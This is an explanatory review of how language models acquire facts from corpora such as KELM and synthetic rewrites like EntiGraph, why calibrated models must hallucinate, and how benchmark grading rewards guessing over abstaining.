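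To write the corpus, the program first grouped triples that could go in a sentence together. It picked one triple about an entity at random, added the one whose relation had most often appeared in the same Wikipedia sentence as the first triple's relation, and continued up to a maximum of five triples. Each triple went into only one group. This produced about 18 million groups, and T5 wrote a sentence for each. A BERT model trained on human ratings then scored how well each sentence matched its triples, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 1%.

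Eight volunteers rated the sentences for a random sample of 200 groups, with two raters for each group. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentences averaged 4.60 for fluency and 4.36 for meaning. A 5 for meaning meant that the sentence captured the triples fully and added nothing. A version of T5 fine-tuned on WebNLG alone, writing one sentence per triple, averaged 4.16 for fluency and 4.12 for meaning. The two raters' scores for meaning correlated only moderately (0.56). The raters compared the sentences with the triples, so a sentence that accurately repeated an error in Wikidata would have scored 5 for meaning.

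In one of the paper's examples, Wikidata records that a footballer called Edu was a member of the team Tigres UANL, with a start date of 1978 and an end date of 1983 as qualifiers. The program turns this statement into three triples, one for the membership and one for each date. T5 then generates the sentence "Edu, who was born in 1949, played for Tigres UANL between 1978 and 1983."

| Part of the Wikidata statement | In the triples | In the sentence |
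|---|---|---|
| Item number of the player | replaced by "Edu (footballer, born 1949)" | "Edu, who was born in 1949" |
| Start and end dates | two separate triples | kept here, because all three triples were in one group |
| References | dropped | absent |
| Rank | dropped | absent |

The grouping procedure does not ensure that a date stays with the statement it qualifies, so dates are kept only by chance. Without dates, it would still be true that Edu played for Tigres, but "X is the mayor of Y" might not be. References and ranks are lost earlier, when the program extracts the triples, because the format has no place for them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Corpus for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training (KELM)* lists about 8 million records, which matches the size of the aligned training set, and each record has only two fields, the triple and the sentence. If both of Louis Armstrong's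 birth dates went through this pipeline, both would appear as equally unqualified statements of fact.

A KELM sentence is not independent evidence for the fact in the triple it was generated from. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which also generates text from triples.

### How Google tested the sentences

Agarwal and colleagues tested KELM with REALM, a model that looks things up in a separate collection of documents, normally Wikipedia. During training, REALM retrieves relevant documents to help it fill in a word, name or date hidden in a news sentence. The researchers grouped the KELM sentences by subject into 5.7 million documents and added them to the collection, which increased its word count by about 14%. They also tried adding the raw triples. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

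| Documents REALM could retrieve | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | LAMA, Google-RE | LAMA, T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 38.84 | 40.80 | 67.36 | 68.18 |
| KELM only | 22.58 | 41.19 | 62.81 | 57.76 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 40.28 | 42.91 | 76.32 | 68.80 |
| Wikipedia and KELM | 41.47 | 43.90 | 80.30 | 69.13 |

Adding KELM improved results on every test, most of all on Google-RE, which tests facts about births and deaths. Adding the raw triples instead produced over half of the improvement on every test, and about two thirds on T-REx, so the facts mattered more than the prose. The gain on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, is smaller than it looks because REALM's developers had reported a score of 40.40 with Wikipedia alone, which Agarwal and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

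REALM could look up the KELM documents when it answered questions, and it was never trained to predict their text. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find and read these sentences, but not that a model trained on them would remember the facts, although the paper's title presents the corpus as material for "Language Model Pre-training".

Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test in *SKILL*. They continued training T5 on a mixture of half ordinary web text and half either KELM sentences or the matching raw triples, hiding the subject or object of each fact for the model to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs and tested it on closed-book questions. For comparison, they trained another copy on extra web text alone. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers from the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

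| Test | No extra training | Web text | Web text and KELM | Web text and triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 45.90 | 47.25 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 26.26 | 27.65 |
| TriviaQA | 42.21 | 40.99 | 42.95 | 43.54 |
| Natural Questions | 32.27 | 31.08 | 32.60 | 32.74 |

The gains are small, and the triples did at least as well as the sentences. The 800-million-parameter model was trained on about 16 passes over KELM, but it scored 34.16 on FreebaseQA, compared with 34.01 when trained on web text alone. Moiseev and colleagues found that Wikidata triples directly answer most of the questions in FreebaseQA and WikiHop, so a lack of facts in the corpus cannot explain most of the wrong answers. They suspect that smaller models have trouble memorising so many triples. When they trained the same model for about 380 passes on a graph of only 134,741 triples about films, its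 score on questions that need one triple rose from 24.5 to 71.5. Its score on questions that need two triples rose only from 32.7 to 33.6.

### Stored but out of reach

A model can also memorise a text completely and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented people. Real corpora are unsuitable for such a test because they might already contain the questions or something close to them. Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, every person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order.

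The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them with questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
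| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, different wordings in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, different wordings in random orders | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact correctly over 99% of the time. Their 9.7% accuracy on questions comes mostly from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. The paper's abstract gives this accuracy as 0%. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

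The training objective helps to explain this. When the model reaches the employer's name, the loss is

$$-\ln p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

and the model can lower it by using any of the preceding facts. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city nearly always identify the person without the name. The model can learn that somebody born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton works at Meta. A question that contains only the name then gives it nothing to go on.

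To check, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name appeared. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it was nearly 100% accurate before any of the facts had appeared. Because the wording and order varied, the person's name was the only reliable clue, so the model associated the facts with it.

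This may also explain why triples did so well in the T5 experiments. To fill the gap in "Pulp Fiction, award received, ___", a model has only the subject and the relation. The KELM version, "Quentin Tarantino won the ___ in 1994 for Pulp Fiction", also includes a director and a year. And because KELM puts each triple into one group, it usually states a fact in only one wording, the same condition in which the biographies failed. The comparison isn't exact, since T5 learns by filling gaps and had already been trained on a great deal of text about many of these entities.

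Two further results limit the conclusion. Mixing the questions and answers into the first stage of training, so that they made up most of the entries, raised accuracy on the held-out people to 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Not every fact needs rewriting, either. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although that group's biographies hadn't changed. Training on the extra people apparently led the model to store facts by name. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

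A real web corpus has many such "celebrities", so the failure is probably less severe there than in the basic experiment, but it has not gone away. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on restatements, questions and implications. Repetition led to lower accuracy on new questions about the same facts, though the answers were often roughly right.

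*Common Corpus* (2025), a large open training corpus, presents Wikidata in an even plainer form than KELM does. It contains Wikidata statements converted directly into strings such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", followed by the available translations in up to 300 languages. The translations might help, since Allen-Zhu and Li mention that adding French versions raised accuracy on their biographies to about 40%.

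### EntiGraph: more wordings and more links

If models need varied training text, another model can generate it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) expands a small set of documents into a much larger corpus and continues a base model's pretraining on that corpus. Its generator, EntiGraph, first prompts a language model to list the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It then gives the model the document again with two or three of these entities and prompts it to describe how they relate. A document with $n$ entities has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triplets, so 30 entities yield 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, each of which can prompt a different text. KELM covers only direct relations. It may state that X is the parent of Y and Y is the parent of Z without stating that Z is a grandchild of X, and EntiGraph can fill in such links.

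The researchers used GPT-4 to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. After training on the expanded text, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly answered 56.22% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions without seeing the documents, up from 39.49% before (guessing would give 25%). Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered its score. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but the benefit grew much more slowly with the amount of text. A standard retrieval system, which looks up passages for the original model to read, reached 60.35%, so EntiGraph achieved 80% of the improvement from retrieval. Using both gave 62.60%.

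Many of these documents are science fiction. "Correct" here means agreeing with the document, and the method would teach a false document's claims just as well. GPT-4 could also introduce its own errors, so EntiGraph includes the source text each time it uses GPT-4.

It seems odd that rewriting helps when it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a toy model in which a document is a set of entities with arrows between those it relates directly. Training on the document memorises the arrows. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random, and if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, it writes text linking the first to everything along the chain. After $t$ steps, the share of pairs that the model has learned is roughly

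$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs linked in the source and $C$ governs how many more the chains can reach. The fraction $\mu(k)$ of these are pairs that a step supplies with probability $a_k$. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks to nothing and accuracy levels off at $p + C$. In a large document with two outgoing arrows per entity on average, that ceiling is about 63%. It corresponds to the document's deductive closure, because rewriting can't supply what doesn't follow from the source.

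The formula fits the measured scores closely, but a sum of exponentials can fit many curves that rise and flatten. The toy model also assumes that links always chain, but if Ann employs Bob and Bob dislikes Carol, little follows about Ann and Carol.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 is much stronger than the model trained on its output, so some of EntiGraph's success could have come from facts already stored in GPT-4. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against that. In its method, a model is prompted to propose ways of studying a document, such as making a timeline or linking new facts to familiar ones, and then to write texts that apply them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own output did better (66.25%) than one trained on the output of a 70-billion-parameter model (62.26%). The first column below gives scores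 on obscure questions answerable from Wikipedia, and the second on questions about company filings.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 6.00 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92 | 10.49 |
| Paraphrases | 25.74 | 17.64 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.87 | 17.16 |
| Active Reading | 63.33 | 26.83 |
| Active Reading, with the type of test given | 66.25 | 25.16 |
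| None, but with the right document to read | 65.85 | 44.36 |

The synthetic questions contained the test answers slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. The researchers credit diversity, which they measured by how few phrases the texts shared. They didn't run EntiGraph, saying that its developers had found it weaker than synthetic questions.

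Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, studied which kind of variety matters. Using 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical case reports, they compared training on paraphrases with training on the same number of tokens of new explanations, written as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. In a setup close to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions about stated facts rose from 34.3% before training to 37.5% after paraphrases and 42.3% after explanations alone. On questions that required inference, the scores were 41.7% after paraphrases and 50.9% after explanations. The explanations did better even though they contained the exact answer phrases less often. They were worse than the original documents for teaching the model to reproduce exact wording, so here too the ability to recite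 a text did not track the ability to answer questions about it. Paraphrasing helped only when the model was trained on small batches of text, so the biography result may be a poor guide to large-scale pretraining.

Retrieval has been hard to beat. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million tokens from the same articles and books that EntiGraph used. EntiGraph, Active Reading, paraphrases and synthetic questions all levelled off below retrieval when used alone. A half-and-half mixture of questions and Active Reading documents reached 67.0%, a relative improvement of 2.6% over retrieval. The questions seem to teach the model how to recall, since even questions about unrelated medical records improved its recall of the stories. This resembles the biography models that saw questions from the start. With a further refinement, the method beat retrieval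 in five of six combinations of model and test. However, Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the originals contain to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many.

All of these collections are much smaller than Wikidata or Wikipedia. When Lin, Berges and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to their training set, the model's recall of the original articles fell sharply, even when the set included less than 2% of Wikipedia. They restored recall by raising the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters larger, and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles, producing a trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of the questions in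 SimpleQA, a set chosen to be hard for language models. The model it was trained from scored 7.3%, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%.

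## The birthday example: why an error-free corpus still yields false answers

Even WikiExpert answered fewer than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly. More or truer text might help, but some false answers would remain even if every statement in the corpus were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for an idealised kind of fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Three of the second paper's four authors were at OpenAI when it came out.

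In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, meaning that no rule lets anyone work it out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. People write many such sentences, so a good predictor of text has to give them a fair amount of probability. But if a model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false.

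### The "Is-It-Valid" task

Take a finite set of plausible strings, such as statements or short documents, and divide it into the valid strings $V$ and the errors $E$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text. The corpus is free of errors, so $p(E)=0$. The base model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate is the probability that it generates a string from $E$:

$$\text{err} = \hat p(E)$$

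Kalai and colleagues compare generating strings with the apparently easier job of judging them. In their *Is-It-Valid* task, half of the test strings come from $p$ and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. The task is to label each string as valid or not. Any language model can do this if somebody adds a cut-off: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Call the share of wrong labels $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Then

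$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $A$ is the set of strings above the cut-off, then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ is the gap between how often the model generates strings from $A$ and how often they occur in real text.

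The proof treats strings above and below the cut-off separately.

1. Take an error above the cut-off. It makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. So these errors contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as they do to the misclassification rate.
2. Let $B$ be the set of strings at or below the cut-off. The classifier wrongly rejects the valid ones. They make up a share $p(B)$ of real text and half that share of the test, so twice their contribution to the misclassification rate is $p(B)$.
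3. By the definition of $\delta$, the model generates strings from $B$ with a probability of at least $p(B)-\delta$.
4. Few of these can be valid. There are at most $|V|$ valid strings in $B$, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, for a total of at most $|V|/|E|$. The remaining probability, at least $p(B)-\delta-|V|/|E|$, falls on errors.
5. Adding the errors above and below the cut-off gives the bound.

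If a model can't tell true statements of a certain kind from false ones, but generates such statements as often as people do, many of the ones it generates will be false.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model generates strings from $A$ too often, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant slightly below 1, and then rescaling so that everything still sums to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to that constant. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a $\delta$ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is a weak kind of calibration, because a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero.

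### A thousand birthdays

The same bound holds for questions and answers, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ counted per question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is 2/364 and the cut-off is 1/364.

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true. A hundred celebrities account for 800 of them, with eight statements each. The other 200 statements are about 200 people who appear only once. The *singleton rate* is the number of singleton facts divided by the number of statements, which is 200/1,000, or 20%. (Dividing by the number of people would give 67%, which is not the quantity in the theorem.)

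The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the corpus is missing. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A statement picked at random from the corpus has a 20% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention, because this is true of 200 of the 1,000 statements. So another birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the corpus. This *Good–Turing estimate* can be off for any particular corpus, but averaged over all the corpora that the source might have produced, it differs from the true value by at most $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of statements, or 0.001 here.

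Now take a calibrated model that has memorised all 1,000 statements, and ask it about people as often as the source mentions them. For the 20% of questions about people outside the corpus, it can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off, so the Is-It-Valid classifier rejects every date for these people, including the right one. True statements about them make up 10% of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%, and the bound is

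$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\times 0.10 \;-\; \frac{2}{364} \;-\; 0 \;\approx\; 19.5\%$$

The model's actual error rate is $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9%.

A more capable model could not avoid this problem, because nothing in the corpus bears on the birthday of somebody it doesn't mention. The proof can therefore treat that date as if it had been drawn at random after training ended. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the dates for such a person, its expected error rate on this part of the test is one half.

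The unavoidable errors in this example concern people who are missing from the corpus. The model answers correctly about all 200 people who appear once, and their number matters only because it shows how many others are missing. Real models do worse because they can memorise a fact and still fail to retrieve it when asked, as the biography experiments showed.

The theorem's guarantee also needs far more data than the example has. It holds with 99% probability only after subtracting another term for bad luck in sampling, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$. For 1,000 statements this term is 2.4, which exceeds any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an average. The term falls to about 0.1 with 1.5 million statements and to 0.005 with a billion. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound could not handle birthdays with a dataset of any size, because it subtracts 300 times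 the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 0.82. The earlier bound suits facts like Alexa Wilkins's lunch, where false versions vastly outnumber true ones.

Putting "I don't know" into the corpus doesn't solve the problem either, because a calibrated model learns to abstain only as often as people do in the text and guesses the rest of the time. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" with 99% probability for everyone outside the corpus and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the 365 dates. It makes almost no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model's $\delta$ is about 0.2 if the source never abstains, which cancels the 20%. But whenever new text gives such a person's birthday, this model's loss on the date is $-\ln(0.01/365)$, or 10.5. A model that guesses has a loss of only $\ln 365$, or 5.9, so pretraining favours guessing.

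### Errors outside the bound

The singleton bound is zero when every fact appears more than once in the corpus. Most country capitals do, and models rarely get them wrong. A model may still name Sydney as Australia's capital because many training documents contain that error, but both papers exclude this case by assuming an error-free corpus. Experiments on corpora that contain both a right and a wrong answer to the same question address it.

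References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Publishers and authors want people to find their work, so most titles appear on several web pages and few should be singletons. Yet invented references, like the one Lenat and Marcus's physician received, are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't account for one of the most troublesome kinds of error.

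The bound also doesn't force errors on facts that follow a rule, such as spelling or which of two numbers is larger. A model can still get these wrong if it represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two had a more basic limit. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half the time when this sentence and the same one about a man are equally common.

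Another limit is that the theorem assumes users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. The error rate would be lower if they asked mainly about celebrities and higher if they asked mainly about their neighbours. Nobody has measured the singleton rate of birthdays in a real web corpus and compared it with a model's errors on real users' questions, so the 20% figure is best read as an illustration.

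### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title seems to imply it. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can reduce hallucinations while making models less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

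*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli that Kalai and colleagues cite, makes the stronger claim in its title. Kalai and colleagues' database program is a counterexample only if abstaining doesn't count as an error. They agree that no model could answer every question correctly. For instance, a model might be asked to decrypt a message that no computer can decrypt in a reasonable time.

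Kalai and colleagues describe two further results, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is compatible with the database program, which never errs but can do very little. It suggests that the practical question is how much valid output a model has to give up to keep its errors rare.

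### Varying the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. A "monofact" is a singleton fact. They copied each fact a random number of times, using a distribution in which a few facts get very many copies, and then drew the training data from the enlarged pool. Changing the shape of the distribution changes the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in February 2026.

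The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each training example was a film record with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which helps to explain why the error rate stayed below the singleton rate. Bigram models can also easily combine parts of different true records, because they predict the year, for example, from the genre alone. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory made fewer errors.

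They then deliberately made some models overconfident by counting a small part of the training data twice. Doing this with 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the error rate in some cases. The effect disappeared once every example counted twice, because that restored the original proportions.

The second set of experiments used four small transformer models fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false statements. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements from T5-small, the smallest model, by about 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

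The timing of this repetition mattered in a way the theory doesn't predict. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models, benefited only from early repetition, and by only 8 to 10%.

These results support the link between rare facts and false output, but the remedy has a drawback that Miao and Kearns acknowledge. A model trained this way may keep returning to the facts it saw most often. It then makes fewer false statements when writing freely because its output is less varied, not because it has learned more birthdays, which resembles the trade-off between validity and breadth. Repeating singletons would also lower the number of facts that appear once without adding any information about the people missing from the data. The theorem assumes independent samples, so it gives no reason to expect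 that this repetition would help.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to avoid false answers by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Developers compare and select models by their scores, so a model that abstains when unsure looks worse than an otherwise identical one that guesses.

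They checked ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains something made up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about a similar list of tests. It adds that reinforcement learning from human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, a cause that changing the tests would not remove.

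The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q > t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. Exams such as India's engineering entrance test and older versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want them added to the main tests that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests attract less attention.

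Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models from 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages of wrong and missing answers below follow from the published scores and may be off by a point.

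| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two answers compared | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | Two answers compared | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | Two answers compared | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two answers compared | 34 | 20 | 46 |

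Answer comparison removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which went from 5 to 28 on a scale where 100 is perfect. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method scored higher at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, though, they used a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

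The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The experiment shows that the scoring rule decides which of two procedures looks better, but nobody trained otherwise identical models under the two rules to test whether the grading causes guessing. The models also guessed too much when the rule discouraged it. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero when they gave a single answer, so they would have done better by never answering. Either they overestimated how often they were right or they failed to act on the rule, and post-training would have to fix that before a new scoring rule could help users. Kalai and colleagues also raise the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use.

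A penalty for errors must come with a reward for knowledge. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on a well-known Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

Some test-makers have changed their grading. Artificial Analysis' main index of model quality now weights accuracy on its factual test at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest starts guessing, its combined score on these two parts rises only if more than about 56% of its guesses are right.

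### Where deployed models stand

The most recent closed-book scores come from that same test, AA-Omniscience. In it, Artificial Analysis, which compares models from different developers, asks difficult questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. The test defines *hallucination rate* unusually, as the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A rate of 88% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of a model's answers are false.

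The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original questions with a score of 44. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original test with 3,000 questions, leaving out the ones that most models had mastered, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The italicized figures below are approximate and derived from the published ones.

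| Model | Version | Net score | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 13 | 54 | *41* | *5* | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 20 | 57 | *37* | *6* | *86* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68 | *22* | *10* | *69* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | *59* | *5* | *37* | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the new version, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it declined far more often and gave about a quarter as many wrong answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that abstention can keep errors rare in a deployed model. The drawback is that Gemini 4 Carbon left over a third of the questions without a full answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but didn't reach the top three on net score.

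Grading rules can change which model looks better. FACTS, a set of tests from Google, includes closed-book questions scored by accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives late-2025 scores of 76.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that on AA-Omniscience, at around the same time, Claude Opus 4.5 came second to Gemini 3 Pro with a net score of 10, and GPT-5 was not in the top three. The two tests use different questions, but they also score "I don't know" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave that answer much more often than the others on SimpleQA. With web search, the three models' scores on FACTS were much closer together, at 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%.

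All of these scores depend on answer keys that may contain mistakes. Google researchers made SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, partly because some of the answers in OpenAI's original were wrong. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and found that 86 models scored almost the same on these as on the public ones (a correlation of 0.991). This is good evidence that models haven't just memorised leaked answers, but not that the key is right. Errors in the key matter more as models improve. A key with 2% of its answers wrong would hardly affect a comparison between models that err on 40% of questions, but it could account for a large part of Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% error rate.

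## Training on corpora that give both a right and a wrong answer

The theorem about birthdays assumes an error-free corpus, but real corpora contain contradictions. As the Sydney example showed, a model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, whichever answer is right. Real models never quite reach that minimum because their capacity and training are limited, so they fit some patterns better than others. If true answers were easier to fit than false ones, training would favour true answers even though the loss formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

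Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* by training small models on mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions. The paper is a single-author preprint that has also appeared under the title *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Krestnikov withdrew three of the first version's claims in the current version.

### Two kinds of wrong solution

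Both titles refer to a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing each token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the compressed corpus. Correct solutions all follow from the same few rules of algebra, but a model has to memorise random errors one at a time because they follow no rule. Krestnikov originally hypothesised that this difference gives correct solutions an advantage that disappears when the wrong solutions follow a rule of their own.

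The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. One problem is to simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$.

- The correct solution expands this to $6x+15-4x$ and gets $2x+15$.
- A solution with a random error makes a slip at some step, for example by writing $6x+15-4x=2x+11$. The slips differ from problem to problem.
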